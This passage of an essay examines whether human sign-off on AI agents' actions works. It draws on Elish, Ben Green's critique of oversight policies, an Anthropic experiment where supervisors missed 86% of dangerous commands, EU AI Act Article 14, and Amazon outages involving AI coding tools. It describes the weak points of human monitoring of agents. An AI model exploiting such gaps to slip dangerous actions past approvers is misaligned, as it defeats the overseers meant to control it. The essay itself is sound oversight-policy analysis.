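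One of Elish's examples is Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. Ice blocked the plane's speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots suddenly had to fly by hand with confusing information. They made serious mistakes and received much of the public blame. Elish argues that the automation had contributed by leaving pilots with little practice at flying by hand.

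The clerk who approves the report.csv email could end up in a similar position. The log would record the approval, even though the prompt hadn't shown where the file's contents came from.

Ben Green makes a broader argument in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), which reviews 41 such policies. It has two steps:

1. The evidence suggests that people can't reliably do what these policies expect of them, such as noticing when an algorithm is wrong.
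2. The policies therefore create a false sense of security. They make it easier to justify using a flawed algorithm, and they let agencies and vendors shift responsibility to front-line staff.

Green proposes that before using an algorithm, an agency should have to justify using one at all and show evidence that its proposed form of oversight works. The public could then review the justification and evidence.

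Green was writing about government decisions, but the first step of the argument seems at least as strong for coding agents. In Anthropic's experiment, their supervisors missed 86% of dangerous commands. The second step is harder to test. A firm that couldn't point to human approval might use the agent less, or might use it just as much without any check.

Defenders of approval can reply that these criticisms apply to bad oversight. A named person who understands the work, has time to examine it and can refuse without being punished makes an organisation more accountable. Because that person has to explain the decision afterwards, they have a reason to ask questions beforehand. OpenAI's package service, where different staff saw different warning signs, may be an example of what happens without such a person. An approver who had to review the open alerts before testing resumed in July might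 have connected them.

This reply is convincing for a small number of important decisions, but much less so for a stream of routine prompts, because the approver won't have enough time. In the study of four approval screens, people took a median of 33 seconds per decision with the best screen. At that rate, a clerk with 200 prompts a day would spend nearly two hours on them.

Firms can test whether their approvers meet these conditions. They can occasionally insert a request that should be refused but would do no harm if approved, count how many people refuse it, and check whether managers support those who do. The firm also needs to remain liable, because naming the clerk as the person responsible does little for suppliers if the clerk can't afford to compensate them.

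### What EU law requires of human oversight

The EU's AI Act requires human oversight of the AI systems it classes as high-risk. According to the National Law Review, these include systems used in employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure. The requirement would probably cover an agent that screens job applicants but not one that reconciles invoices.

The company that supplies the system has to design it so that people can oversee it effectively. The 2024 text, on the European Commission's *Article 14* page and in a copy published by activeMind.legal, says that overseers must be able to:

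- understand what the system can and can't do, and monitor it for problems
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use it, or override its output
- interrupt it with a stop button or something similar

The compliance guide *Human Oversight (Article 14 EU AI Act)* explains that the organisation using the system also has duties under Article 26, which requires it to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority. This is close to what defenders of approval ask for, though the guide's list doesn't include time to do the job.

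These duties don't apply yet. They were due to take effect in August 2026 for stand-alone systems, but the EU postponed them the month before. Under the amended *Article 113*, they will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems in the listed areas, such as employment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules, such as medical devices.

Article 14 doesn't set a minimum catch rate or explicitly require anyone to show that overseers stop errors. Other parts of the 2024 text require suppliers to test their systems against the Act's requirements and to document an assessment of the oversight measures. A regulator could read these duties as requiring evidence that oversight works, but the Act doesn't specify what evidence would be enough. These requirements fall short of what Green proposes. A supplier might satisfy Article 14 with a clear screen, a warning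 about automation bias and a stop button, even if the overseers miss most errors.

Warning people about automation bias may not help much. *Automation bias in the AI Act* argues that the Act's duty to make people aware of the bias is difficult to enforce. It also argues that the Act focuses on suppliers and doesn't adequately address design and context as causes of the bias. A supplier can't control, for example, how many decisions an employer expects each overseer to make in an hour. The survey by Wu and colleagues also found little evidence that awareness of problems makes people careful.

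### Sign-off rules after outages

Some organisations respond to a failure by requiring another person's approval. In December 2025, Amazon's cloud business, AWS, had an outage that the Financial Times later linked to an AI coding agent. Amazon replied that the cause was a role with the wrong permissions, which could have happened with any tool, and that the outage affected one service in one of its 39 regions. It nevertheless confirmed that it had added several safeguards, including "mandatory peer review for production access", meaning access to live systems.

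The Financial Times reported, according to The Decoder, that the engineers involved hadn't needed a second person's approval, which AWS would normally require. The AI tools had the same permissions as the engineers using them. The Stack points out that AWS didn't say who counts as a peer or whether the rule covers access by agents. If Amazon is right about the cause, narrower permissions would address it more directly than another reviewer, who might not notice that a role was too broad.

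A more famous example is unconfirmed. In March 2026, after outages on Amazon's shopping site, the press reported that junior and mid-level engineers would need a senior colleague to sign off AI-assisted changes. *‘Proceed with caution’* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports both this claim and Amazon's denial. Amazon has also said that reports of new approval requirements for engineers using AI tools are false.

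Amazon accepts that one of those outages involved an AI tool. An engineer followed inaccurate advice that the tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. There was already a person between the AI and the live system, and a second reviewer who consulted the same wiki might also have trusted the advice. Amazon also says its systems allowed the mistake to have a broader impact than it should have, which sign-off doesn't fix.

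InfoQ's *Anthropic Outlines its AI-Powered Code Review Process for Claude Code* (2026) describes how Anthropic's Claude Code team combines automated checks, AI review and human approval depending on the risk of each change. The team aims to spend less time on manual review without causing more faults or outages.

Amazon hasn't published any measured effect of the AWS rule, and a count of outages before and after would be weak evidence. A company that averages four serious outages a quarter, occurring independently, will have two or fewer in about 24% of quarters by chance. Companies also tend to add rules after an unusually bad period, so the number would probably fall even if the rule did nothing. A company could learn more by introducing the rule on randomly chosen systems first, comparing their outages per change with those of the other systems, and counting urgent repairs delayed by waiting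 for sign-off.
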